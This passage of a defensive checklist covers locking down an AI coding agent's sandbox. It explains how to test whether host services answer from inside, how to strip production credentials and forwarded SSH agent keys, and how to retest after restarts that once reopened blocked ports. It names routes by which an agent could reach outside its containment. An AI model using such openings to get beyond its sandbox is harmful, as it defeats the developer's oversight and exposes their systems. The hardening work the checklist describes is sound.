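3. From inside the sandbox, test whether each one accepts a connection, both through localhost and through any special name for the host. A failed connection is better evidence than a setting that is supposed to block it.
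4. If a service answers, find out what it can do outside the sandbox. Stop it, move it inside, give it fewer rights or require a secret that the agent cannot read.
5. Check which database the project's settings name and what its account may do. Remove production credentials, and look for other keys that the agent can read or use, including those in a forwarded SSH agent.
6. Review shared folders, permitted sites, forwarded ports and saved credential approvals. Close whatever the current task does not need.
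7. Install updates, restart the sandbox and repeat the connection tests. In earlier versions of Docker Sandboxes, a restart could lift the block on ICMP traffic or reopen a port that the developer had closed.
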